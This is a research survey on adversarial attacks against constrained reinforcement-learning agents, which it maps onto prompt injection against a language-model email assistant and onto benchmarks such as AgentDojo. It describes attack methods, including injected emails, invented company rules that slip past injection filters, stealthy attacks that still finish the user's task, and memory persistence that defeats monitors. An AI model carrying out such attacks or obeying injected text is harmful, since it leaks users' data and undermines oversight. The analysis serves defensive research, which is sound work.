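As before, a smoother policy or a smaller perturbation set lowers the bound. Liu and colleagues also conclude from the *p* term that an agent should stay away from unsafe states. This advice is sensible but hardly changes the bound, because *p_max* cannot exceed 1, while γ/(1 − γ) is 199 in their experiments (γ = 0.995).

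They call the bound tight because it falls to κ when there is no perturbation or when the policy ignores its observations. This is weaker than the usual meaning of tight, because it doesn't show that any real attack comes close to the bound in other cases.

A different guarantee avoids these constants. If a policy's expected cost is at most κ under the maximum-cost attack, it is feasible under every attack in the perturbation set, because by definition no other attack in the set produces a higher cost. This suggests training a safe agent on observations that the maximum-cost attacker has falsified, penalizing it for the violations that actually occur, and continuing until its cost under attack is below the limit.

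The guarantee holds only for the perturbation set used in the test, and only if the attacker finds the true maximum. It also applies only to the average over many runs, so individual runs may still exceed the limit.

Passing the same test against the maximum-reward attacker gives a weaker guarantee. If the policy stays feasible under that attack, neither that attack nor any other can make it earn more than the optimal policy, so no attack can turn it into a tempting policy. But an attack that lowers the reward could still make it break the constraint.

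### Experiments with simulated robots

Liu and colleagues trained a car, a drone and the Ant robot on two tasks each. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for following a large circle, part of which lies outside the permitted area. Both tasks have tempting policies, because a robot can earn more reward by speeding in Run or leaving the permitted area in Circle.

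The basic training method was PPO-Lagrangian, which raises the penalty for violations when the agent's cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The attacker could change each measurement by up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. The researchers trained each agent with five random seeds and tested every policy for 50 episodes per attack.

They compared several ways of making the agents robust. One added random noise to the observations during training. Another used the regularisation method of Zhang and colleagues, with the penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The new methods trained the agent under the maximum-cost or the maximum-reward attack. The table gives average reward and cost per episode for the car.

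| Task | Training | No attack: reward / cost | Maximum-cost attack: reward / cost | Maximum-reward attack: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | Ordinary | 561 / 0.16 | 625 / 184.04 | 625 / 184.08 |
| Car-Run | Random noise | 557 / 0.00 | 584 / 183.78 | 583 / 183.88 |
| Car-Run | KL-regularised | 534 / 0.00 | 567 / 13.77 | 567 / 11.79 |
| Car-Run | Against maximum cost | 506 / 0.00 | 553 / 0.00 | 549 / 0.02 |
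| Car-Run | Against maximum reward | 498 / 0.00 | 549 / 0.02 | 552 / 0.04 |
| Car-Circle | Ordinary | 447 / 1.32 | 248 / 38.56 | 296 / 89.23 |
| Car-Circle | Random noise | 430 / 0.06 | 289 / 70.90 | 313 / 95.23 |
| Car-Circle | KL-regularised | 436 / 0.34 | 295 / 126.30 | 469 / 94.19 |
| Car-Circle | Against maximum cost | 270 / 0.00 | 264 / 1.44 | 248 / 8.99 |
| Car-Circle | Against maximum reward | 275 / 0.00 | 219 / 2.21 | 281 / 1.66 |

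On Car-Run, the attacks raised the ordinary agent's cost from 0.16 to about 184 in 200-step episodes, close to one violation per step, and raised its reward by 11%. The two attacks had almost the same effect because the car gets more reward on this task by breaking the speed limit. Training with random noise did not protect the agent, since random errors rarely resemble the ones an attacker would choose.

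KL regularisation reduced the cost on Car-Run to between 12 and 14, still more than twice the limit of 5. It didn't help on Car-Circle, where the maximum-reward attack raised the regularised agent's reward from 436 to 469 and its cost from 0.34 to 94.

Liu and colleagues also tried using their own attackers to choose the falsified observations for the regulariser. This worked better on Car-Run with the maximum-cost attacker, but in some other tasks the robots learned almost nothing. They attribute these failures to the attackers choosing observations that normally call for high-reward actions. The regulariser then trains the agent to respond to these observations as it would in a less rewarding state, so the agent unlearns useful behaviour.

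Adversarial training brought the cost on Car-Run close to zero under both attacks, but it reduced the reward the agents earned when not attacked by about a tenth. On Car-Circle, it reduced that reward by about 40%. The drone lost even more on its Circle task, where the agent trained against the maximum-cost attack earned 310 when not attacked, compared with 707 for the ordinary agent. One would expect these losses if the agents stay further from the boundary of the permitted area to leave room for error.

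The maximum-reward attack was not always stealthy. It maintained or increased the ordinary agent's reward in four of the six tasks, but reduced it from 447 to 296 on Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 on Drone-Circle. An exact maximum-reward attack could never reduce the reward, because the attacker could always leave the observation unchanged, so the practical attack was well short of the maximum in those two tasks.

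The maximum-cost attack had the same weakness. In all six tasks, agents trained against it incurred a higher cost under the maximum-reward attack than under the maximum-cost attack. In five of them, that higher cost exceeded the limit of 5, reaching 13.48 for the drone on Run. If the maximum-cost attack had been exact, no other attack could have caused a higher cost. So these agents did not meet the condition for the guarantee, even where their cost under the practical maximum-cost attack was well below the limit. Adversarial training made them much safer, but the experiments don't establish that any of them is safe against every attack in the set.

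Liu and colleagues found the same vulnerability in agents trained with three safe reinforcement learning algorithms other than PPO-Lagrangian. They acknowledge that adversarial training takes a lot of computation, because it attacks every observation the agent collects, and that it may be unstable in more complex problems. Training one agent took between four hours and seven days on four processors.

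### Tests with newer attacks

Research on observation attacks still deals mostly with reward. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, for example, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) train agents against an adversary that tries to minimise their reward. Andam and colleagues impose a constraint, but it sets a minimum reward under the worst attack, so an agent could still earn that reward unsafely. A few studies from 2026 have returned to the expected cost.

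*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on policies that Liu and colleagues had released. The earlier attacks needed access to the agent's critics, which an outsider would rarely have. The new attacker had only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the task environment. It used these to estimate which states the agent was avoiding and to train a substitute agent for preparing the attack. Recordings of a different agent doing the same task worked about as well.

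Their results support the finding that reward can conceal a loss of safety. On a driving simulator, the strongest attack raised the average cost from 0.01 to 11.93, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. The drone's Run task gave more mixed evidence. Stronger attacks raised both its cost and its reward, but the reward stayed below its level without an attack, so an operator who knew the normal level could have noticed the drop.

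Fan and colleagues also compared the defences, and the ranking was different. With perturbations of up to 0.10, adversarial training reduced the car's cost on Circle from 97 to about 66, which is still far from safe. On the drone's Run task, the adversarially trained agents had costs of 210 and 108, compared with 66 for the ordinary agent. The best defence was KL regularisation with observations from the maximum-cost attacker, which reduced the cost to 0.8 for the car and 0 for the drone. Regularisation also reduced the reward when there was no attack, from 1,137 to 553 on the drone's Run task.

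These perturbations were twice as large as the ones Liu and colleagues used for the car, and four times as large as those for the drone. Fan and colleagues also tested only one trained policy for each combination of defence and task. Their results show that adversarial training can lose its advantage when an attacker uses perturbations outside the set the agent trained on, but don't contradict the earlier results for small perturbations.

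A wider margin of safety also helped. Cars trained with another algorithm, FOCOPS, drove more slowly on the Run task and earned 721 to 794 instead of 853. They incurred no cost under perturbations of up to 0.10. At 0.20, their cost rose to between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster car.

Cost per episode can understate the harm if an attack ends the episode early. When Fan and colleagues increased the perturbation from 0.01 to 0.20 on the drone's Circle task, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The rate of violations per step nearly tripled, but the total cost fell at the larger perturbations because the drone had less time to incur it. Early endings may also explain why Liu and colleagues measured a cost of only 20 on this task under the maximum-reward attack, in which the drone lost most of its reward.

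The attack also worked on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The attacker altered the compressed version of the camera image that the robot's controller received, and the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and all 5 runs with random noise of the same size. The attacker would need access to the robot's software, since Fan and colleagues did not try to fool the camera itself.

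In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that builds up over time and tries to raise the agent's cost while lowering its reward. The attack limits how much the false part of the observation can change from one step to the next, and relaxes this limit as the episode goes on. On a Run task with a simulated ball, it raised an ordinary agent's cost from 4.55 to 241.54. An agent trained against the maximum-cost attack had a cost of 29.32 under this attack, compared with 4.58 under the one it had trained against.

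Both attacks used the same perturbation set. If the agent responds only to the current observation, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP and gains nothing from memory, so the exact maximum-cost attack would do at least as much damage as any attack that builds up over time. The difference between 4.58 and 29.32 is therefore further evidence that the practical maximum-cost attack can miss much stronger attacks.

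Xu and colleagues propose training the agent on an estimate of its worst possible cost. They calculate which actions the agent might take in response to any permitted observation, and assume the one with the highest cost at each step. On the four tasks tested, agents trained this way had costs between 0.18 and 3.84 under the new attack. Under the maximum-cost attack, however, they had higher costs than agents trained against it, for example 15.56 compared with 8.58 on the ball's Circle task.

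Zhu and colleagues extended the problem to teams of agents, where an attacker falsifies the observations of only some members. The others may be able to compensate, for example by moving out of the way of a robot that has gone off course. The attacker therefore chooses actions for the victims that would remain high-cost even if their teammates responded as helpfully as possible. They proved an upper bound on the added cost that is proportional to the size of the perturbation and to the square of the number of agents attacked. Zhu and colleagues suggest that attacking more agents may therefore do more harm than using larger perturbations, although an upper bound does not show how fast the actual cost grows.

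## How does a language model agent fit this model, and where does the fit fail?

The robots in these experiments read a short list of measurements, and the attacker shifted each one by a small amount. The email assistant reads text that strangers wrote in whatever words they chose. A theorem about the robots can apply to the assistant only if each part of the model has a counterpart in an email system.

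Actions fit the model better than the other parts do. *PIPETTE: Prompt Injection Purple-Teaming for Robust LLM Agents* (2026) defines an action as some text together with a set of tool calls, and a run ends at the first action without a tool call. A tool call has a definite effect on the world, such as a new message in someone's mailbox, just as a robot's action moves its joints.

### State and observation

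In an SA-MDP, the adversary changes what the agent sees but not the true state. An attacker who emails the assistant changes the true state, which includes the mailbox, and the mail tool returns the message accurately. In McMahan and colleagues' terms, this is a state attack.

Some injections are observation attacks in the strict sense, because they change what the agent observes without changing the state of its environment. When Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool returned a block of instructions instead of the normal answer, nothing in the developer's cloud account had changed. Formal descriptions of injection often don't distinguish these attacks from ones that also change the environment. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the attacker's text *p* replace what the agent observes at one step, oₜ = p, whether the text comes from an email, a web page or a document.

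The difference matters because finding a good defence is NP-hard against observation attacks but not against state attacks on an agent that sees everything. Treating the injected email as a state attack therefore seems to make a hard problem easy. There also seems to be a policy that is best from every state, which the three-state example lacked. An inbox with an injection is then just another state, and the best response is to answer the supplier's question and ignore the text below the signature.

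But the assistant doesn't see the full state. It sees a message's text without knowing for certain who wrote it, and it may have no record of what the user has approved. Suppose a message says that the user approved a transfer yesterday. A colleague may be reporting a real approval, or an attacker may have invented one. If the text is the same in both cases, the assistant has a partially observable problem. The NP-hardness comes from this kind of uncertainty, so the defence remains hard to compute whatever the attack is called.

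The assistant could resolve this ambiguity by checking the claim against a record of approvals that only the user can write to. Without one, it has to allow for both possibilities. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) model a language model agent that never sees the true state of the world and builds an internal state from its recent observations and actions. They note that one internal state can correspond to several true states, and that it then counts as safe only if none of them is a failure. By this standard, the assistant has to ask the user before sending the contract whenever the approval might be false.

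A polynomial running time would be of little use even for an agent that sees everything, because the time is polynomial in the number of states, and the state includes the text of every message. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token passage has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, and each version makes a different state.

McMahan and colleagues extend their results on attacks to linear environments, in which the difficulty depends on the number of features that describe a situation instead of the number of states. But the extension also requires the agent's policy to be linear, and a language model's policy is not.

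### What the attacker can write

In the robot experiments, the perturbation set *B(s)* held only observations close to the true state, which Zhang and colleagues call "neighboring" states. This limit doesn't suit an email, because the attacker can write a single word or several pages.

The attacker can place text only in certain parts of what the agent reads. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) list emails, web pages, shared documents, calendar entries, database records and stored notes as places an attacker might write to. They assume that the attacker cannot alter the user's request, the system prompt or the tool descriptions. For the email assistant, *B(s)* would contain every inbox that matches the real one except in the text of messages from outside the company. The colleague's request to move the meeting to Thursday would be the same in all of them.

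The theorems about SA-MDPs allow a set like this. The agent can still learn from its observations, because the attacker can't reach some of the fields. An assistant that ignored all outside mail could still move the meeting, but it would never answer the supplier.

The practical methods depend much more on small perturbations. Liu and colleagues search for attacks in small steps, and changes to words have no comparable steps. The bound on lost value has a similar problem because it depends on the worst observation in the set. Suppose one passage reliably gets the assistant to forward the contract, which it would otherwise never do. The total variation distance is then close to 1, and the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

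### A policy that reads its own history

The policy in an SA-MDP responds only to the current observation. A language model agent responds to its whole context. *PIPETTE*, *IterInject* and He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, all define this in nearly the same way. Before step *t*, the context is

hₜ = (request, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where each *a* is an action and each *o* is what the tools returned. The model then draws its next action from π(a | hₜ). *PIPETTE* also includes the system prompt.

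A false sensor reading affects a robot for one step. If the attacker stops, the robot gets correct readings again and behaves normally. Liu and colleagues rely on this in their bound on the harm from a single false observation. But when the assistant opens an injected email at its second step, the text stays in its context at every later step. The bound therefore doesn't apply, even though the attacker has interfered only once.

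Zhang, Xu and colleagues concentrate on attacks that exploit this. The injected text enters the context when the agent reads something, stays there through several harmless steps, and takes effect only when the agent is about to change something, for example by sending a message. By then, the context also contains the user's request and other documents, so the same action can have more than one explanation. The assistant may be sending the contract because the user asked for it or because of instructions in an email. *AgentSys* (2026) likewise describes the attacker's aim as getting instructions into the agent's working memory, where they keep affecting its decisions.

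The agent's own output also becomes part of the context. If the assistant reads an email that falsely claims the user has approved the transfer, and then writes in its notes that the user has approved it, the context contains the false claim twice. Deleting the email would not undo its effect, because the claim would remain in the notes.

Such an agent can be fitted into an MDP by treating its whole context as the state. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou et al., 2026) does roughly this, defining the "agent state" as the user's task together with all the text the agent has retrieved so far, its reasoning and its actions. The policy then depends only on the current state, as the theory requires. But this state doesn't record whether the text the agent has read is true, so the cost of an action is no longer a function of the state alone. If the text describes a transfer, for example, the cost of making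 it depends on whether the user really approved it, which the agent can't determine from the state.

The number of states also grows quickly. Even if a tool could return only ten different results, there would be ten billion possible sequences of results after ten steps. McMahan and colleagues show that an attacker facing an agent with memory still has an ordinary MDP to solve if the attacker tracks the same history. The size of this MDP is polynomial in the size of the environment and the policy, but only if the policy is written as a table with an entry for every history, which is impossible in practice for a language model.

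Some agents also store notes that they reuse in later tasks. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, point out that the usual defences reset for each task, while an attacker's text can remain in memory. If a defence stops an attack in 95% of tasks and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure exceeds one half after 14 tasks.

Failures may well not be independent, so Wu and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't need this assumption. Suppose everything a monitor sees inside the tasks has the same joint probability distribution with or without an attack. The monitor's detection rate then equals its false alarm rate, however capable the monitor is. To do better, it needs evidence from outside the tasks, such as a reliable record of where each stored note came from.

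### When the task and the rule are also text

The designer of an MDP fixes its reward and cost functions in advance. Training fits a robot's policy to these functions, and the trained robot doesn't need to read them. An adversary that falsifies the robot's observations can make it misjudge where it is, but the robot still does what its task would call for in the place it sees. The adversary can therefore only make the robot do things it would do in response to some permitted observation.

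The email assistant reads its task in the user's request and its rule in the system prompt. Both are in the same context as the email, so an injection can change what the assistant takes its task or its rule to be. The real reward and cost don't change, because the user still wants the supplier's question answered and an unapproved transfer is still a violation. But developers train language models to carry out almost any request, so an assistant that mistakes the attacker's text for its task might do nearly anything its tools allow.

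The assistant still sees the user's real request, word for word. The mistake happens when the model combines the request with the email and treats the email as having authority it doesn't have. An SA-MDP that made the request part of the state and let the adversary falsify it would therefore misdescribe the attack.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes an agent that had to collect negative reviews from a website. Some of the review slots contained what looked like an announcement from the site's administrators requiring visitors to accept new terms. The model wrote in its reasoning that the announcement blocked access to the reviews. It accepted this nonexistent rule, and the attack succeeded. The same model resisted a differently framed injection on a related task. In another case, DeepSeek-R1 made a factual mistake while looking for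 a deadline in an email, deciding that the attacker's button was there to reveal the rest of the content.

An injection can also change the criteria an agent uses for a task without changing the task itself. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) examines models that classify text, for example by deciding whether an email is spam. Such models often list criteria and then apply them. The attacker puts false criteria in the email, along with reasoning that appears to support them. The model may then adopt these criteria and reach the verdict the attacker wants while still doing the task the user requested.

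A false rule may be more dangerous than a false command for an agent under a constraint. He et al. show an injection that describes a made-up company procedure without the usual phrases about ignoring earlier instructions. It got past PromptArmor, a defence that looks for injected text. If the email assistant accepted a notice saying that contracts no longer need approval, it would violate the real rule while following the rule as it understood it.

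Pandya and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining failure in terms of outcomes. Their example is a shopping agent that must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. No text the agent reads can change whether the balance has fallen below that amount. Text also can't change the value of the email assistant's cost function, as long as the designer computes it from the real record of approvals. An injection can then deceive the assistant about its rule, but it can't hide the violation from anyone who measures the cost this way.

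### What the attacker wants

The adversary in an SA-MDP tries to make the agent's total reward as low as possible. Someone who writes an injection usually wants one particular action. *IterInject* states this as a search for the text *p* that maximises

Pr( the target action occurs at some step | oₜ = p )

Reinforcement learning already has models of attackers with specific goals, including the one by McMahan and colleagues. *RAT* (2024) changes the SA-MDP so that the adversary maximises a separate reward, based on human preferences about how the victim should behave. The problem of attacking a fixed policy is still an ordinary MDP, so a specific goal does not complicate the theory of attacks.

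It does mean the game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker can gain without the user's task failing. An attacker who wants the contract may even prefer that the assistant also answers the supplier's question, since a user who gets normal service has less reason to investigate. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trains a language model to write injections, with a reward that depends on both the attacker's goal and the user's task. That training problem is itself an MDP, but each step adds one token to the injection, and the victim's entire run only determines the reward at the end.

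Chen, Chen and colleagues attacked agents based on four language models, using 510 cases from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks with injections. Depending on the model, their attack succeeded in 17.5% to 47.8% of cases. In 38% to 60% of the successful attacks, the agent also completed the user's task. An operator who checked only whether the agent finished that task would have missed these attacks.

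Liu and colleagues would call such an attack stealthy, since the reward doesn't fall. But it is not a maximum-cost attack, because the attacker may want only one stolen contract. Some successful attacks have no cost under the stated rule. Wang, Zou and colleagues describe an assistant that writes to the right person but adds a phishing advertisement. The email assistant's rule only restricts who may receive documents, so this attack would have a cost of 0.

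A designer can still use the worst case, since a limit that holds under the maximum-cost attack holds whatever the attacker wants. But the assistant may then have to be more careful than necessary. Suppose the rule covers all documents, but attackers only want contracts. An assistant that checks every contract and sends lunch menus without asking would be safe from these attackers. It would fail against a hypothetical attacker that wants as many violations as possible, because that attacker would also get it to send lunch menus.

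To account for what attackers want, the designer has to solve the defence game for an attacker that pursues its own interest. McMahan and colleagues note that no general method for this is known. Their polynomial-time method for tasks with a limited number of steps works even if the attacker has its own goals, but it still requires that the agent sees the full state and that the attacker can't falsify observations.

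The two kinds of attacker also differ in what they know and when they act. An SA-MDP adversary sees the true state and chooses a new observation at every step, whereas someone who sends a hostile email typically writes it once, before the run begins. He et al. call an attacker "realistic" if it doesn't know the user's task, the agent's design or its defences and can't watch the agent at work. They also test an "adaptive" attacker that knows all of this and improves its text over many attempts, but they consider such an attacker unlikely in practice.

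A guarantee against an adversary that adapts at every step also covers one that must choose its text in advance, but it may overestimate the danger from the second. Suppose half of all users ask about invoices and half about meetings. One text works in 60% of the invoice runs and none of the meeting runs, and the reverse is true of a second text. An attacker who knows the task succeeds 60% of the time, while one who must choose a single text in advance succeeds 30% of the time. The second attacker can narrow this gap by writing conditions into the text, requesting one action if the user asked about invoices and another if not, and leaving the agent to check which applies.

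### The Cheap Talk MDP

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) studies an adversary with much less power than the one in an SA-MDP. This adversary can only add a message to what the agent, called the victim, observes. In a Cheap Talk MDP, the victim sees the true state *s* and a message *m = f(s)*, and chooses its action from π(a | s, m). The message doesn't affect the rewards or how the environment responds to actions. The adversary can't hide anything from the victim or see the victim's actions.

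The text below the supplier's signature fits this description well. It hides none of the other messages, and it doesn't change what the tools do or what the user wants. The SA-MDP lets an adversary replace the true observation, which someone who only sends an email cannot do.

The message never affects the rewards or the environment, so a policy that ignores it can get as much reward as the best policy in an environment without messages. An ideal defence therefore exists, whereas an SA-MDP may have no optimal policy. Lu and colleagues also prove that a learning method that always finds an optimal policy in ordinary MDPs will still find one here, although the adversary may slow it down.

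They prove a stronger result for a victim that stores its policy as a table, with a separate entry for every pair of state and message. If all messages start with equal entries, the adversary cannot influence what the victim learns. The victim meets only one message in each state, so changing the messages only changes which entries it fills in. A neural network has no separate entries, and what it learns about one input affects its response to others. Any influence on the learning must therefore come from how the network generalises.

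This result assumes that the adversary keeps using the same messages. If it switched to new ones after training, even a victim using the table would look up entries it had never updated. Injections are usually new in this sense, so the result explains where the weakness comes from but does not show that a table would be safe.

Lu and colleagues tested the adversary against neural networks on three simple control tasks and a small version of the Atari game Breakout. Victims trained with hostile messages learned much less than those trained with random messages or zeros. An adversary that sent helpful messages made victims learn faster. An adversary trained with an older method, which adjusted its messages while the victim was learning, did less harm in the end because the victim learned to ignore it.

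Lu and colleagues then tried to take control of the trained victim. In Reacher, one of the control tasks, the victim learned to move a robot arm to a blue circle, but the adversary's goal was to move it to a yellow one. During training, the adversary taught the victim to associate certain messages with certain movements, and during the test it used these associations to steer the arm. The adversary did nearly as well as an agent that controlled the arm directly, even though it had never practised on that victim.

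Full control of the victim in Reacher depended on influencing it during training. To test what messages could do at test time alone, the researchers trained other victims with random messages, then trained an adversary directly against each finished victim. Even with this practice on its target, the adversary could not reach the best possible score in Reacher. A comparison in a pendulum task suggests why. Victims trained with the planted messages responded to changes in the message with a much wider range of actions, and ten separately trained victims all responded in much the same way.

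Someone who injects text into an email normally has no influence on how the developer trained the model, but they may not need it. Developers deliberately train language models to respond to instructions in text, so the models already have the responsiveness that the adversary had to plant in Reacher. Similar training also makes many models respond in similar ways. This is only an analogy, since the victims in these experiments were small networks that controlled simple machines, but it may help explain why an attacker can do more to a language model at test time than the Reacher results suggest.

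The model also leaves out messages that an email assistant needs, because messages in a Cheap Talk MDP are never useful for deciding what to do, except by repeating information about the state. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest filtering out any information that other people might control. For the email assistant, this would remove the supplier's question along with the injection. The assistant has to distinguish the injected passage, which may be cheap talk, from the message that contains it, which is not.

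### Adversarial policies

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) object in *Adversarial Policies* that attackers can rarely alter another agent's observations directly. A pedestrian can change a self-driving car's camera images by moving, but can't add noise to chosen pixels. They therefore model the attacker as a second player in the same environment, whose ordinary actions change the true state. The victim observes these changes accurately, just as the assistant accurately sees the email a stranger sent.

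In one of their games, a simulated humanoid robot (the runner) tries to reach a finish line while another (the blocker) tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the games. The researchers then trained an adversarial blocker against the same runner, and it won 86%. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Training this blocker took less than 3% of the time steps used to train the runner. A blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1% of the games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result.

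To check that the adversarial blocker won by affecting what the runner saw, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, false position for its opponent. This blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker, but it lost 78% against the normal blocker, compared with 47% when it could see its opponent. Similarly, an assistant that never opened outside mail couldn't be misled by a stranger's email, but it would be much less useful for ordinary work.

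Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's wins from 87% to about 10%. But repeating the attack on the retrained runner produced a new blocker that won at least as often as the first, by lying where the runner would trip over it. Gleave and colleagues take this change of method as a sign that the retraining did protect the runner against being confused, and that the attacker had to resort to physical interference.

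They also suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the attacker controls more of what it sees. In a wrestling game, the adversary did much better with humanoid robots, whose joint positions the victim saw as 24 numbers, than with four-legged robots, whose joint positions it saw as 15. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it compares only two kinds of robot and their bodies differ in other ways too. If the rule holds, email is a risky input for an agent, because an attacker can choose every word of a long message.

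The false impression arises in these experiments the same way it does in the email attack, but the victim's position is simpler in one respect. The runner faces a single opponent that never tries to help it, whereas the assistant works for its user partly by serving the people who write in, most of whom are honest.

### How injection research describes the agent

In a recent paper on injection, Zhang, Xu and colleagues separate the agent's internal context from the external environment, which includes the inbox and the files. At each step, one function chooses an action from the context, a second adds the results to the context, and a third applies the action's effects to the environment. This separation is useful for stating a rule, because deception in the context can lead to a violation in the environment.

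Their definitions of a successful attack vary. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out an unauthorised action that affects the environment. The test used by He and colleagues is pass-or-fail for a whole run, based on the tool calls and, where possible, the final state of the environment. In *AgentSys*, an injection occurs as soon as the agent's actions or observations differ from those in a run without it, even if nothing harmful happens. If another component blocks the assistant's attempt to send the contract, the attack has failed under the first definition, but an injection has still occurred under the third.

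*AgentSentry*, *AttriGuard*, *IterInject* and *AgentWatcher* measure completed tasks and successful attacks, but do not give the agent a reward function, a cost function or a limit κ. The measurements can partly replace these missing parts. If achieving the attacker's goal always breaks the rule, and this can happen at most once per run, the attack success rate estimates the expected cost under the attack tested, but not under the worst attack. Without a value for κ, we can't tell whether a success rate of 1% is acceptable.

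Other work on language models does include these parts. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) treats an agent's task as a POMDP and scores each run separately for helpfulness and safety, which resemble reward and cost. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) defines a complete constrained MDP for text generation, with cost functions that must stay within bounds. In that MDP, the agent's actions are its choices of words, and there is no adversary. Pandya and colleagues define failure precisely, but their model also has no adversary choosing the observations, which depend on the true state through fixed probabilities.

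A model of the email assistant would have to combine these elements. Let *P* be the set of texts that an attacker could place where the assistant will read them, and let the policy *π* respond to the whole context. The designer then wants to

maximise V(π), subject to Cost(π under p) ≤ κ for every p in P

where V(π) is the value when there is no attack, and the cost counts unapproved transfers as they really happened, whatever the context says about them. This is close to the problem that Liu and colleagues solved approximately for robots. The differences are that *P* contains texts instead of small errors, that one text can influence every later step, and that the assistant learns its task and its rule from the same context as the attack.

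| Element of the model | Counterpart in the email assistant | Quality of fit |
|---|---|---|
| True state | Mailbox, documents, request and approvals | Good, but there are far too many states to list |
| False observation | Hostile text in what a tool returns | Partial: the text is often really in the mailbox |
| Perturbation set | Any text in the fields an attacker can write to | Good in form, but without a limit on size |
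| Policy | The model's response to its whole context | Partial: one injection can affect all later steps |
| Action | Text and tool calls | Good |
| Reward | Completion of the user's task | Partial: the agent learns its task from text |
| Cost | Transfers that the user has not approved | Partial: an injection can misstate the rule |
| Limit κ | The rate of violations the designer accepts | Good, but injection papers rarely state one |
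| Adversary | The author of the hostile text | Partial: wants a particular action and often writes only once |

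## What do injection benchmarks measure, and what have they found?

Injection benchmarks estimate some parts of this model by experiment. They give an agent ordinary tasks, put hostile text in the material it reads, and count how often it carries out the attacker's task. One example is AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024).

### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo simulates four settings: Workspace (email, a calendar and cloud storage), Banking (accounts and payments), Travel (booking systems) and Slack (a team's messages). The agent works through tools that change the simulated environment, so a payment it makes moves money from one account to another.

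Hofer and colleagues, two of whom helped create the benchmark, say it pairs user tasks with injection tasks in more than 900 combinations. A user might ask the agent to send a team leader a summary of unread emails, while the attacker wants it to send the calendar to an outside server. The benchmark inserts the attacker's text among realistic material at marked places in each environment, such as an email body or a file.

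When the run ends, one short program inspects the environment to check whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it completed the attacker's. No language model judges the result, and an agent that announces a transfer but makes a faulty tool call doesn't count as compromised.

AgentDojo also runs each injection task as if the user had requested it, to see whether the agent can do it, because an agent can resist an attack just by being unable to carry it out. Hofer and colleagues found that Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, was harder to attack than Qwen3-4B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, but it also completed fewer ordinary tasks. They suspect that some of its resistance came from difficulty following complex instructions.

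The email assistant would fit this design. Its user task would be to answer the new mail, and the injection task would be to send the contract to an outside address. The checks would search the sent messages for the replies and the contract.

### Reading the scores as reward and cost

AgentDojo produces three main scores, and each estimates a quantity in the constrained MDP. Utility without an attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no injection. It estimates the value V(π), if a completed task earns 1 and there is no discounting. Utility under attack estimates V(π) when the agent reads the hostile text. The attack success rate (ASR) estimates the expected cost when the agent reads that text, if each successful attack is a single violation.

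These benchmarks count only the harm the attacker asked for. Suppose an injection confuses the email assistant into sending the contract to another customer instead of the attacker. The benchmarks would count this as a failed attack, even though the contract leaked.

The scores also ignore severity. One injection task in AgentDojo is to email a friendly greeting to a stranger, and another is to delete a file. Each counts as one success, so two agents with an ASR of 5% could pose very different risks. The scores don't add up repeated violations either, so leaking twenty contracts in a run counts the same as leaking one. A cost function could handle both problems by assigning a higher cost to leaking a contract than to leaking a lunch menu, and adding up the costs over the run.

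The usual scores also don't show whether the agent completed the user's task in the runs where the attack succeeded. When Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, their attack succeeded in 47.8% of runs and the agent completed the user's task in 75.3%. From these two numbers alone, both could have happened in anywhere from 23.1% to 47.8% of runs. They also reported the actual joint rate, which was 28.8%. The table gives their results for each setting, and its last column is the joint rate divided by the ASR.

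| Setting | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Both | Share of successful attacks in which the user's task was also completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 21.4% | 84.3% | 6.4% | 30% |
| Banking | 60.8% | 68.5% | 33.8% | 56% |
| Travel | 33.3% | 60.0% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Slack | 66.7% | 80.0% | 56.4% | 85% |

In Travel, nearly every successful attack left the user's task undone, which would have given the user a reason to investigate. Most successful attacks in Slack gave the user no such warning. The averages don't show this difference. Liu and colleagues' definition of stealth also compares averages, so an attack that rarely succeeds can look stealthy even if it ruins the user's task every time it works.

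An attack can also succeed more often while becoming less stealthy. AgentVigil, an older automated attack, raised the ASR on DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 39.2%, from 32.9% with AgentDojo's own injections, but the share of runs in which both tasks succeeded fell from 21.0% to 16.5%.

### Other benchmarks

InjecAgent, which Zhan and colleagues released in 2024, gives the agent prepared inputs instead of letting it work through a whole task. Its attacks are meant either to make the agent take a harmful action directly or to make it look up private data and send it to the attacker.

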